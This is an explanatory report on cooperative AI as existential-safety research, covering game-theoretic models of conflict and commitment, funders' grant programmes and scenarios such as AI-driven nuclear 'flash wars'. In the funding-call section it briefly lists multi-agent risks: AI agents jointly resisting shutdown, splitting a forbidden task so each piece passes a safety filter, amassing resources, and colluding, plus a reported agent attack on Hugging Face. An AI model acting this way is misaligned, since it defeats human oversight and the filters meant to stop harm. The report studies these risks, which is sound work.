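# Cooperative AI as existential-safety research

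## What do "cooperative AI", "alignment" and "existential safety" mean?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, and the people and institutions they act for, can find and keep to outcomes that benefit them jointly. It borrows heavily from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some of its researchers say they work on it to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Other people suspect the field mostly makes everyday dealings run more smoothly.

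In 2023 Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI X-risk Research Podcast, put that suspicion to Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Filan asked whether this was a matter of life or death, or whether it would just be nice to have "a little bit more kumbaya". Oesterheld answered that it depends on the interaction. He accepted the kumbaya description for some interactions between AI systems, where the stakes are low. But he thought that if governments make some of their decisions with AI, a conflict between governments becomes partly a conflict between AI systems, which could pose an existential risk. His example was an ordinary territorial dispute between nuclear powers, with AI making some of the decisions. He added that existential risk was most of his motivation for the work.

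That answer contains two claims, one about what the research deals with and one about why Oesterheld does it. Both could be true even if the research does not change the risk.

### Cooperation between whom?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, improve their joint welfare. AI systems can cooperate with each other, as when self-driving cars of different brands try to travel in a close convoy. They can also cooperate with people, though self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at junctions. People can also cooperate with each other through AI, for instance by using machine translation. The paper also includes a planner's perspective, in which researchers redesign the platform, policy or market where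 agents meet rather than the agents themselves.

Oesterheld's central case is much narrower. Two parties, such as companies or governments, each build an AI system, and the two systems then meet in a situation where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive interaction. In pure conflict, as in chess, the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues argued that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options, if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine learning had nonetheless given pure conflict a good deal of attention. By Dafoe and colleagues' rough keyword count, papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed 10–15% of their citations of multi-agent work to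 research on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers.

Dafoe and colleagues took the agents' fundamental preferences as given, so "cooperative" does not mean that the research aims to make AI systems kind. Two selfish firms stay selfish, and researchers study whether they can find and keep to a deal that both prefer to a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), does not always take preferences as given. Its researchers study bargaining between agents with fixed goals, but they also study how an AI system might come to value harming others for its own sake.

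The field's boundaries have stayed loose in other ways too. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which makes grants in the field, offers an introductory course called *What is Cooperative AI?* that describes the aim as improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit. This covers both the dangers of interacting AI systems and the use of AI to help people cooperate. The definition is wide enough to include both a meeting scheduler and an arms-control verifier. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that without a precise scope the term might acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning".

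### How two competent agents end up worse off

Most of the case for the field rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory. Suppose two countries have agreed to limit a weapon, and each uses an AI system to decide whether to keep to the limit (cooperate) or secretly break it (defect). Each number is a payoff, the value of an outcome to one country, counting everything that country cares about. Country A's payoff comes first.

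| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A's *best response*, the choice that gets A the most given what B does, is therefore to defect in both cases. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1.

That result is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. A country that switched to cooperating while the other kept defecting would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation gives each side 3, which is better for both, but it is not an equilibrium because either side could go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

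Neither system has made a mistake, and a more intelligent system in A's place would do the same calculation and get the same answer. Oesterheld told Filan that ordinary training mainly teaches an agent to respond well to its surroundings, and that an agent can do this very well and still end up in a bad equilibrium. Neither system has disobeyed its owner either, since the payoffs are the owners' own. Vincent Conitzer, with whom Oesterheld studies, writes in his lecture slides that "(Intelligence + value alignment) still allows game-theoretic tragedies".

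Filan raised the natural objection that in real life people would talk it out or set up some means of enforcement. Talking alone does nothing for the two countries, because each already knows all the payoffs, and A still does better by defecting whatever B announces. Enforcement does work because, as Filan said, it changes the game.

Suppose A visibly and irrevocably binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B then gets 3 by cooperating but only 1 by defecting, because A would defect too, so B cooperates. This works only because A's commitment is conditional. If A had bound itself to cooperate no matter what, B would have defected and taken 5. A's commitment is an example of a *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe its maker will carry out. Oesterheld thinks very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for people,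 because developers can give a system any goal or change its source code.

Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose the countries play the same game repeatedly, with probability *p* of another round after each one, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Each country's expected total from permanent cooperation is 3/(1 − *p*). A country that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is at least one half. So if the game is likely enough to continue, the two selfish countries can keep getting 3 each per round without any change in what they want.

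Dafoe and colleagues grouped the capabilities that cooperation needs into four types, each addressing a different way cooperation can fail. *Understanding* means taking account of what others want, believe and are likely to do. In their example, a researcher is happy to work on either of two problems as long as a particular colleague joins in. If the researcher does not know which problem the colleague prefers, they may end up working apart, which is worse for both. *Communication* helps when each party would do its share if it could count on the other. Two hunters who can catch a stag only together need one of them to say "stag" and be understood. *Commitment* is needed in cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where understanding and communication are not enough. *Institutions* are the surrounding rules and norms, from driving on one side of the road to courts that enforce contracts, and they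 can link one game to others or change its payoffs. The first two capabilities improve information, which would not solve the problem facing the two countries in the table.

In the repeated game, defecting in every round is still an equilibrium. Enforcement makes a good outcome possible without making it the only stable one, a problem that keeps recurring in this field. When the parties differ, there may be many stable outcomes, some better for A and some for B, and they then have to bargain over which to choose. Oesterheld conceded to Filan that some of the tools AI offers for reaching good equilibria also create more equilibria, which typically makes the problem harder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which reports tests of six language models on five mixed-motive problems, likewise distinguishes whether a cooperative equilibrium exists from whether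 a model will recognise and choose it.

### Alignment, AI safety and existential safety

Writers on AI risk often use these three terms interchangeably. Andrew Critch, a researcher who has written at length on extinction risk from AI, argued in a 2020 post that people choosing technical work should distinguish between them.

*Alignment*, in his usage, means getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants. Intent alignment requires only that the system try to do this, while impact alignment requires that it succeed. *AI safety* means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, including those from a self-driving car. *Existential safety* means preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity that are morally at least as bad as extinction. This can include s-risks, which some people consider worse than extinction. The definition is slightly broader than the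 one used a few months earlier in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). *ARCHES* covers only extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters.

In the example of the two countries, both AI systems are intent-aligned, because each is trying to get its own country the best result it can. Yet the countries end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. With the same payoff table, this outcome is a matter of existential safety if the 1 stands for a weapons race that ends in a nuclear war, but not if it stands for a slightly worse trade deal.

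Critch worried that people who treat the terms as synonyms would stop noticing such gaps. He said about half his motivation for writing the post was concern that progress on alignment, which usually deals with one human stakeholder and one AI system, would not be enough for existential safety. Dafoe and colleagues drew the same distinction. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem between a principal (the person or body an agent acts for) and its machine, and said cooperative AI centers on "horizontal" problems between several principals whose preferences all deserve weight.

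Some of the argument over whether cooperative AI adds anything to alignment is only about what "alignment" means. In a broader usage, which Critch acknowledged and set aside, it means that AI as a whole develops in line with human values. Cooperative AI is then part of alignment by definition. Whether it adds anything is a real question only under the narrow meaning, so the rest of this report uses that one.

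Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose existential risks when deployed, but they thought solutions to those systems' safety problems might carry over to more powerful successors. They warned that a technique that works only on weak systems could give a false sense of security. They also expected that issues few people consider part of safety, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of existential safety once AI has enough influence over the world.

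Critch sorted research areas by the simplest arrangement of humans and AI systems to which they apply. In labels such as "single/multi", the number of humans comes first. The table's single/multi example comes from the contents of Critch and Krueger's report, and the other examples come from Critch's post.

| Humans / AI systems | Example of a research area |
|---|---|
| Zero / single | Keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from its training |
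| Zero / multi | Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training several agents by reward in a shared environment |
| Single / single | Preference learning: working out what a user wants |
| Single / multi | Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning |
| Multi / single | Computational social choice: algorithms for voting and other group decisions |
| Multi / multi | Accountability in machine learning |

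The case of two countries and their two systems is a multi/multi problem, as is Oesterheld's central case. Critch thought existential-safety problems tend to become more important and more neglected towards the multi/multi end, though he called the correlation rough. He also granted that single/single work is a good first step. It would be hard to predict how two AI systems will bargain for their owners if neither reliably does what its owner wants.

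Sorting cases by the number of humans and AI systems involved is a limited guide to how dangerous they are. For example, two commuters whose cars negotiate over a parking space are also a multi/multi case. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which supplies much of the field's experimental method, counts as zero/multi only because it can be done with no humans present.

### What would make the research "count"?

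Calling research "existential-safety work" can describe the researchers' *motive*, the *subject* they study, or the work's *effect* on existential risk. People switch between these meanings, which causes a good part of the disagreement about cooperative AI.

Oesterheld was describing his own motive. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a related test for AI safety as a whole, on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it is "aimed at" preventing or reducing harms from AI systems. "Aimed at" could describe the project rather than the person, but either way the test depends on purpose and not on results. This makes it easy to pass. A mathematician who spends ten years on theorems out of a sincere fear of extinction would pass even if nobody ever used them. Motives also differ among people doing identical work. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies conflict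 between AI systems mainly to prevent suffering, and holds that more cooperative systems are valuable to anyone who cares about the long-run future, whatever their reasons. It would be odd if a theorem counted as existential-safety research when one group proved it but not when another did.

A test by subject classifies research by the interactions it studies, so work on nuclear crises passes and work on lane changes does not. Critch and Krueger chose their twenty-nine research directions in roughly this spirit, for their potential use in existential safety, while noting that many would probably attract researchers for unrelated reasons. The payoff table above shows the test's weakness. The mathematics is the same whether the table describes a weapon or a parking space, so a paper can pass simply by naming a grave subject in its introduction. Dafoe and colleagues based part of their case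 on this continuity, arguing that cooperation problems share a structure, from highway driving to pandemic preparedness. If they are right, work on everyday problems might matter a great deal. But even work about missiles may be useless for preventing a war if the structure does not carry over.

Someone worried about extinction should ultimately care about a piece of work's effect, *R*₀ − *R*₁, where *R*₀ is the probability of an existential catastrophe if nobody does the work now and *R*₁ is the probability if somebody does.

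Cooperative AI research can reduce existential safety. Critch judged how helpful a research area is by the services it will probably end up providing, and did not assume that only safety-minded people would use the results. He was unenthusiastic about multi-agent reinforcement learning in general because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He thought the best projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because they might prevent destructive conflicts. But he thought even these could make it easier for machines to cooperate at the expense of humans.

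It can also be close to zero for work that is both excellent and relevant, because *R*₀ already includes whatever others would have done later. If another team would have published the same result next year, the work gets credit only for producing it a year sooner. In an example from his own field, Oesterheld told Filan that human-level AI would probably be at least as good as people at devising better algorithms for finding the good equilibria of a three-player game. He thinks the problems he usually works on are more conceptual and harder to hand over to AI. That is a claim about *R*₀, so his motives and choice of subject can't establish it.

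The choice among the three tests has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline shape what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge results and which researchers the public and politicians treat as experts, and that these effects grow stronger once funding bodies build the boundaries into their structure. They would rather have people weigh every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits than separate catastrophic harms from the rest. A funder with a general remit to reduce harm can follow that advice, and hardly needs to classify cooperative AI at all, but a funder whose money is reserved for existential risk has to draw a line. If it goes by motive, it will fund sincere researchers whether or not their work reduces the risk. If it goes by subject, applicants will frame their work around topics such as nuclear crises in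 order to qualify. Effect is the right test, but applying it means forecasting the effects of technology that does not yet exist, so the funder will have to rely on arguments about mechanisms and about what other people are likely to do.

Critch wrote his post for students and established researchers who were thinking of changing areas. He distinguished an area's helpfulness from its educational value, meaning how much more effective a researcher worried about extinction might become by studying it. Someone choosing a career could reasonably spend two years on multi-agent learning for what it teaches, even if they expected the papers themselves to change very little. A grant-maker funding those papers has less reason to be satisfied with educational value alone.

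## Who counts cooperative AI as existential-safety work, and why?

Oesterheld told Filan that existential risk was most of his own motivation. Others who built up the field give different reasons, some of which have little to do with extinction.

### Motives inside the field

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are most worried about *agential* s-risks, in which agents cause great suffering on purpose, for example by carrying out a threat. They believe several of these are among the largest s-risks, after accounting for how likely each one is. They also think that designing powerful AI systems to be more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to reduce these risks.

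The group conceded that its case is clearer for people who prioritise reducing suffering than for others who care about the long-run future. To the others, it argued that conflict might destroy humanity directly, make other existential risks more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. The argument from waste is the hardest to fit under existential safety, since such a loss might not be permanent.

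The group also thought that few other people were doing this work. It expected progress because preventing only the worst conflicts ought to be easier than also getting everything else people want from AI. But it raised the objection that avoiding catastrophic conflict after alignment has already failed may be harder than preventing that failure.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024), of Carnegie Mellon, gave a reason for working on cooperative AI that requires no special concern for suffering. They expect interactions between AI systems to become more common, and the stakes to rise, as these systems come to control more of the world. Game theory can help analyse these interactions, but AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied, so Conitzer and Oesterheld proposed a game theory of highly advanced AI agents, focused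 on achieving cooperation. In the abstract, they warn of "disastrous consequences" but do not mention extinction.

Researchers may describe the same work differently to different readers. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a list of research areas for people worried about existential risk from AI. Hendrycks had already covered many of the same areas in an academic paper. They explained that the paper lacked a full discussion of existential risk because much of its audience would not have been receptive to one. An academic abstract that doesn't mention extinction is therefore weak evidence about why researchers did the work.

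Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, has a broader aim. His hypothesis, which he thinks is probably true, is that society will be better off if the most advanced AI systems are more skilled at cooperating, even though antisocial groups will also gain from that skill. Dafoe has also considered the possibility that very advanced AI will become so good at cooperating, without anyone working on it, that it solves the world's coordination problems. People could then concentrate on safety and alignment and leave the rest to AI. He sees reasons to doubt this, including that AI systems may find it harder to read each other than people do. If his doubts are correct, alignment alone would leave those problems unsolved, and cooperative AI might matter about as much as aligned AI.

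Ideas pass easily between people with these different motives. While at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group devoted to s-risks, Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the notion of *surrogate goals*. An agent that expects threats adopts an extra goal that barely interferes with its others, such as keeping a harmless button unpressed, so that anyone who wants to coerce it will threaten to press the button rather than to harm something it really cares about. Oesterheld later built a mathematical framework around the idea, called safe Pareto improvements, and in March 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that promises to benefit everyone, held a seminar on them.

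### The foundation and its money

The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit (now Macroscopic Ventures), according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. In a statement on the foundation's first website, the funder said it focused on research on improving "the quality of life of future generations". It also expressed support for the foundation's mission, but did not mention extinction or s-risks.

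Jesse Clifton, however, links the Cooperative AI Foundation to the s-risk motive. He spoke in its seminar series in 2022 as a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the foundation now lists him as a trustee and as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) describes the foundation's purpose broadly. It calls war and climate change failures of cooperation. The trustees hope that AI will improve people's ability to overcome such problems, and that the world will avoid the worst cooperation failures involving AI. People can support these aims whether they fear extinction or only want climate talks to go better.

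The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the foundation shows spending of about £92,000 in 2022, £2.35 million in 2023 and £1.73 million in 2024. At the start of 2026 the register had no later figures, so for 2025 and 2026 there are only announcements of grants and calls. Of the 2024 total, about £1.03 million went on grants, including £278,000 for PhD fellowships. Staff cost £382,000, for an average of six employees, and events cost £250,000. These figures cover only this charity, not what universities and AI companies spend on the same subjects.

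The Cooperative AI Foundation had the money to fund more work in 2024 than it did. It ended the year with £2.72 million in reserve, when its policy required only about £150,000. It received just over 350 grant applications that year and funded three, for £657,000. *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* reports that this was less than half of what the foundation had budgeted for grants. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, although the foundation had deliberately made the scope as inclusive as it could. Staff blamed their own failure to explain what cooperative AI is. The vagueness that Dafoe and colleagues had warned of was by then taking up much of the foundation's reviewers' time.

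The Cooperative AI Foundation narrowed its call for 2025. *Research Grants 2025* gave highest priority to evaluating what AI systems can do and tend to do when cooperation is at stake. The foundation would generally not consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. It was also less interested in work on agents that share a goal, because it believes the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives.

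The foundation's guideline on scale was the most relevant to existential safety. It favored work with a clear path to very large benefits over narrow applications, such as coordination between autonomous vehicles. The foundation's examples of work with large benefits were tools that help vast populations make collective decisions and research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI. But a good tool for democratic deliberation might help hundreds of millions of people without changing the probability of extinction. The guideline therefore excludes much of the work on everyday interactions but still admits some work that doesn't address existential risk.

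The grants themselves are just as mixed. In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation described five recent ones, with four more still to be announced:

| Recipient | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How AI systems acquire goals such as spite during training |
| Uppsala University | SEK 639,830 | How to measure an AI system's ability to coerce others |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 | Risks to international peace and security from interacting AI agents |
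| Harvard University | $213,707 | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| New York University | $150,974 | How an agent can adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners |

The projects on spite, coercion and international security deal with things that could plausibly play a part in a catastrophe. The Stockholm study comes closest to Oesterheld's example of a dispute between nuclear powers, and it received the smallest grant of the five. The Harvard project could save lives, but it could help prevent extinction only indirectly. The New York project is harder to classify because it tests a skill that could be useful in a trade negotiation or a military crisis. Its researchers use a version of the board game Diplomacy to see whether agents can form stable coalitions with strangers without being exploited.

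Harvard and New York University received the two largest sums. This is weak evidence of the foundation's priorities, since the Stockholm grant paid for a scoping study within a single year and the Harvard project runs until 2027.

### From cooperation to multi-agent safety

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered up to $10 million, several times what the foundation had given in grants in 2024. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public funder of research. Individual grants can reach $1 million, and the partners expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

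The detailed call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is about safety among large numbers of AI agents built and deployed by many parties. The funders want realistic test environments, a science of how networks of agents behave, stronger infrastructure for things like identity and commitment, and ways for people to oversee whole populations of agents. Several of the dangers they list are typical loss-of-control concerns. For example, agents might jointly resist being shut down, split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless to a safety filter, or build up resources and influence as a group.

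The agents in those examples are dangerous because they cooperate so well with each other. The term "cooperative AI" suggests that researchers want more cooperation, while "multi-agent safety" allows that cooperation may be either the remedy or the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation itself has adopted the newer language, describing recent incidents as "notably multi-agent", including the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI traced to its own agents.

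The Schmidt Sciences call excludes much of what people have called cooperative AI. It excludes work on helping humans negotiate with each other, so the Harvard project would probably not qualify. It also excludes training an individual agent to be more cooperative if researchers test the agent only alone or in pairs. Simple repeated games don't qualify unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. This condition would rule out the repeated prisoner's dilemma between two countries, although much of the field's theory began with games like it.

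The funders will also reject, "regardless of framing", any project whose main product is a system that performs a task better and whose safety analysis is an afterthought. They refuse commercial product development too, because they want to pay for research that markets would not otherwise produce. Reviewers therefore have to look past an applicant's stated motive to the content of the work, and consider what would happen without the grant. But the call never uses the word "existential", and a project on preventing cascades of failed transactions between shopping agents could satisfy every rule.

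The partners also don't need to agree on why the subject matters. The call cites papers from three of them as inspiration. Google DeepMind's paper considers the possibility that highly capable AI will first emerge as a network of specialised systems, none of them highly capable alone. In that case, multi-agent research could become the main part of AI safety. ARIA's paper argues that agents able to make secure contracts without intermediaries could preserve pluralism and allow new forms of coordination, which is closer to Dafoe's hope of broad social benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks emphasises new kinds of failure, including conflict and collusion.

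### Where others place the work

Other funders and surveys use different names for this work. Shallow Review's map of technical safety research has an entry called *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, which uses "aligning" in the broad sense. The entry lists Conitzer, Oesterheld and Lewis Hammond, the research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, among the people working in the area. Its stated reason for including them is that safety researchers have traditionally studied individual agents, but strategic AI agents may first emerge among many others.

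In another research call, Schmidt Sciences groups risks from interacting AI systems with oversight of superhuman systems, one of the central problems of alignment. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* uses the label "multi-agent security" and includes AI tools that help groups of people share information and reach consensus. A consensus tool could therefore count as multi-agent security for Foresight but fall outside multi-agent safety for Schmidt Sciences and its partners.

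The Cooperative AI Foundation has also tried to get the subject into regulation. In 2024 it took part in drafting the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act, in the working groups on classifying and mitigating risks. The foundation says later drafts included most of the additions it had proposed on multi-agent risks. This suggests that the drafters accepted interacting AI systems as a source of risk, but listing a risk does not establish how large it is or which research would reduce it.

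Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 list is now mainly of historical interest, but they did more than sort work by subject. They rated each area for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and asked whether general progress in AI would solve the problem anyway and whether work on the area would speed up that progress. They also included the main criticisms of each area. Cooperation comes up in their entry on honest AI, where they argued that honesty makes it easier for AI systems to cooperate and harder for them to collude. Four years later, the joint call lists collusion detection as its own research topic.

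Ratings like theirs are forecasts of effect, and nobody has yet been able to check such forecasts for cooperative AI. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who oversees the foundation's research grants, explained in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) that many of the projects had not finished and their long-term effects were still hard to judge. The foundation's first impact report therefore concentrated on what the foundation had done and why it expected this to help. For example, it reported that 74% of those who attended the 2024 summer school came away more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI.

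Labels, grant rules and surveys therefore indicate the subject of the work and, less reliably, the motive behind it, but not whether it reduces existential risk. Judging that requires an explanation of how a failure of cooperation could lead to an existential catastrophe and how the research would help prevent it.

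## How could a failure of cooperation end in an existential catastrophe?

Most failures of cooperation do limited damage. Two countries that can't agree on tariffs, for example, end up a little poorer. For a failure to threaten humanity's survival, or to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, the parties must be powerful enough to do that much harm, and the harm must be irreversible. Researchers have described several ways this could happen. Each requires several steps, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them.

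### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three types, according to the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass, and another on Indian rules. The American rules tell drivers to pull over to the right, while the Indian rules tell them to pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

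*Conflict* happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Examples include war, lawsuits, overfishing, and countries competing to relax their laws. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.

Better AI should reduce miscoordination, because agents with the same goal only have to communicate and understand each other well. It might worsen conflict and collusion, because in those cases agents can do harm by pursuing their goals competently. The routes to catastrophe below therefore all start from conflict, although the slowest also involves something close to collusion.

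The classification doesn't show how bad any of these failures could get. Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose examples "at a more modest scale" than the catastrophes that Critch and others had described, so the claim that such a failure could end in an existential catastrophe needs a separate argument.

### A nuclear crisis with AI in the chain of command

Oesterheld described to Filan the dispute between nuclear powers over Ukraine, in which Vladimir Putin had raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons. Oesterheld didn't think their use was very likely there, but he found it more plausible that they could have been used in the Cuban missile crisis.

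For AI to cause an existential catastrophe through nuclear war, a serious crisis between nuclear powers would first have to occur. AI systems would have to influence the important decisions in that crisis and make escalation more likely than it would have been with people alone. The resulting war would then have to kill everyone or do damage from which humanity never recovers.

Nuclear crises have happened before, and AI is moving into military planning. By early 2025, Palantir had built planning tools on language models, and the US Department of Defense had been evaluating models for similar work. American legislators had introduced a bill requiring human oversight of decisions on nuclear strategy. But even without the authority to launch weapons, an AI system could affect the outcome of a crisis by reporting to a president that an attack is under way, or by ranking the possible responses.

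Speed is the main reason to expect escalation. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but didn't cause it. An exchange was able to suspend trading for a while, but no similar authority can suspend the fighting between two countries at war.

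Critch imagined a "flash war" of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the outcome is the same because the faulty system misinforms them and they have public instructions to retaliate.

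A human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person has other information and is free to doubt the machine. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the Iraq war in 2003. The system's operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted it, and both people on the plane died.

It isn't clear, however, whether AI would make escalation more or less likely overall. Hammond and colleagues also note that AI systems could take in more information than people can during a crisis, consider more possible outcomes and give better-calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty. Language models have escalated in simulated crises, but a well-tested system built for the purpose might behave differently.

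The weakest step is from nuclear war to existential catastrophe. Critch simply assumes that the war in the story kills everyone. A real nuclear war might kill an enormous number of people but leave survivors who could rebuild, in which case it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who relies on this route needs to argue that the survivors wouldn't recover, or that the war would do other permanent damage.

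Nuclear war is an old danger, and AI mainly speeds it up, but Oesterheld mentioned one new source of crises. Countries might race to improve their AI systems, even after the first human-level ones exist, and build them in risky ways to stay ahead.

### How rare disasters add up

In a crisis like this, each side wants the other to back down, but both want to avoid war. Game theorists model this as a game of *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In the table below, A's payoff again comes first.

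| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A stands firm** | 5, 1 | −100, −100 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, A's best choice depends on what B does. If B is going to yield, A should stand firm and take 5 rather than 3. If B is going to stand firm, A should yield and take 1 rather than lose 100. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side stands firm and the other yields. Neither leads to disaster, but each side prefers the one in which the other yields.

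The game also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If B stands firm with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q* from yielding and 5(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 5 − 105*q* from standing firm. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so *q* must be 2/103, or about 1.9%. The same calculation for B gives the same probability that A stands firm.

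Both sides then stand firm at once with probability (2/103)², or about 0.04%. Over 1,000 independent encounters, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − (2/103)²)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 31%. Behavior that is almost always safe in one crisis can therefore be quite dangerous if AI systems repeat it in a great many.

The 31% shouldn't be read as a forecast, partly because it depends on how bad the disaster is. If each side would lose *D* instead of 100, *q* becomes 2/(*D* + 3). If *D* is 1,000, the chance of a disaster in 1,000 encounters falls to about 0.4%. Both sides are more careful when the outcome is worse, which is the basic idea of nuclear deterrence.

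That protection fails if the sides stand firm by mistake. Suppose both always mean to yield, but a fault makes each stand firm in 5% of encounters, independently of the other. Yielding is still the best policy, with an expected payoff of 2.9 compared with −0.25 for standing firm. Yet both sides stand firm in 0.25% of encounters, so the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 encounters is about 92%. Making the disaster worse no longer makes it less likely, because neither side is choosing to run the risk.

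The model leaves out most of what happens in a real crisis. In the model, the two sides can't talk, they know each other's payoffs exactly, and they choose once, at the same moment. Real crises usually escalate in stages, with chances to step back. The model also treats encounters as independent, which ignores reputation and learning. A near miss would probably make both sides more careful. On the other hand, two countries using the same software might make the same mistake at the same time.

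Nothing in the game explains why the players would use the mixed equilibrium rather than settle into one of the safe ones. The table also includes only the players' own losses, not those of the rest of humanity. Filan's broader complaint about game theory was that, according to the former nuclear-war planner Daniel Ellsberg, the United States made little use of it in working out how to fight a nuclear war.

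### Commitments that can't both be kept

A driver playing chicken can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then has to swerve. In the table, the driver who commits first gets 5 and the other gets 1. But if both throw out their wheels before either has seen the other do it, each loses 100.

Daniel Kokotajlo described this competition to commit first in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a post that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research. The post concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He called them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

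An agent loses the race to commit "first" if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. It therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other agent.

Kokotajlo gave an example in which both AI systems only want to protect themselves. Each commits to punishing bullies, but they disagree about what counts as bullying because they use different standards of fairness. One uses the *Nash bargaining solution* and the other the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which are two rules for dividing the gains from a deal.

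A small case shows how the rules can differ. Suppose systems A and B must divide 12 units of a resource and get nothing without a deal. A can use all 12 units, but B can use at most 6. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of gains, which is 6 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 8 units (two-thirds of 12) and B gets 4 (two-thirds of 6).

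If A has bound itself to accept no less than 8 units and B no less than 6, they need 14 between them but have only 12. Each thinks the other is demanding 2 units too many. Both have promised to punish the other for demanding too much, so they go to war.

For such a war to be an existential catastrophe, the two systems must control enough of the world to ruin it. They must also be able to bind themselves irrevocably, and do so before either knows what the other has promised. Kokotajlo, like Oesterheld, thought AI systems would be able to bind themselves much more easily than people can.

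States have long wanted to make their threats credible. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues point out that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. A government that wants others to believe its threats therefore has a reason to remove people from the decision.

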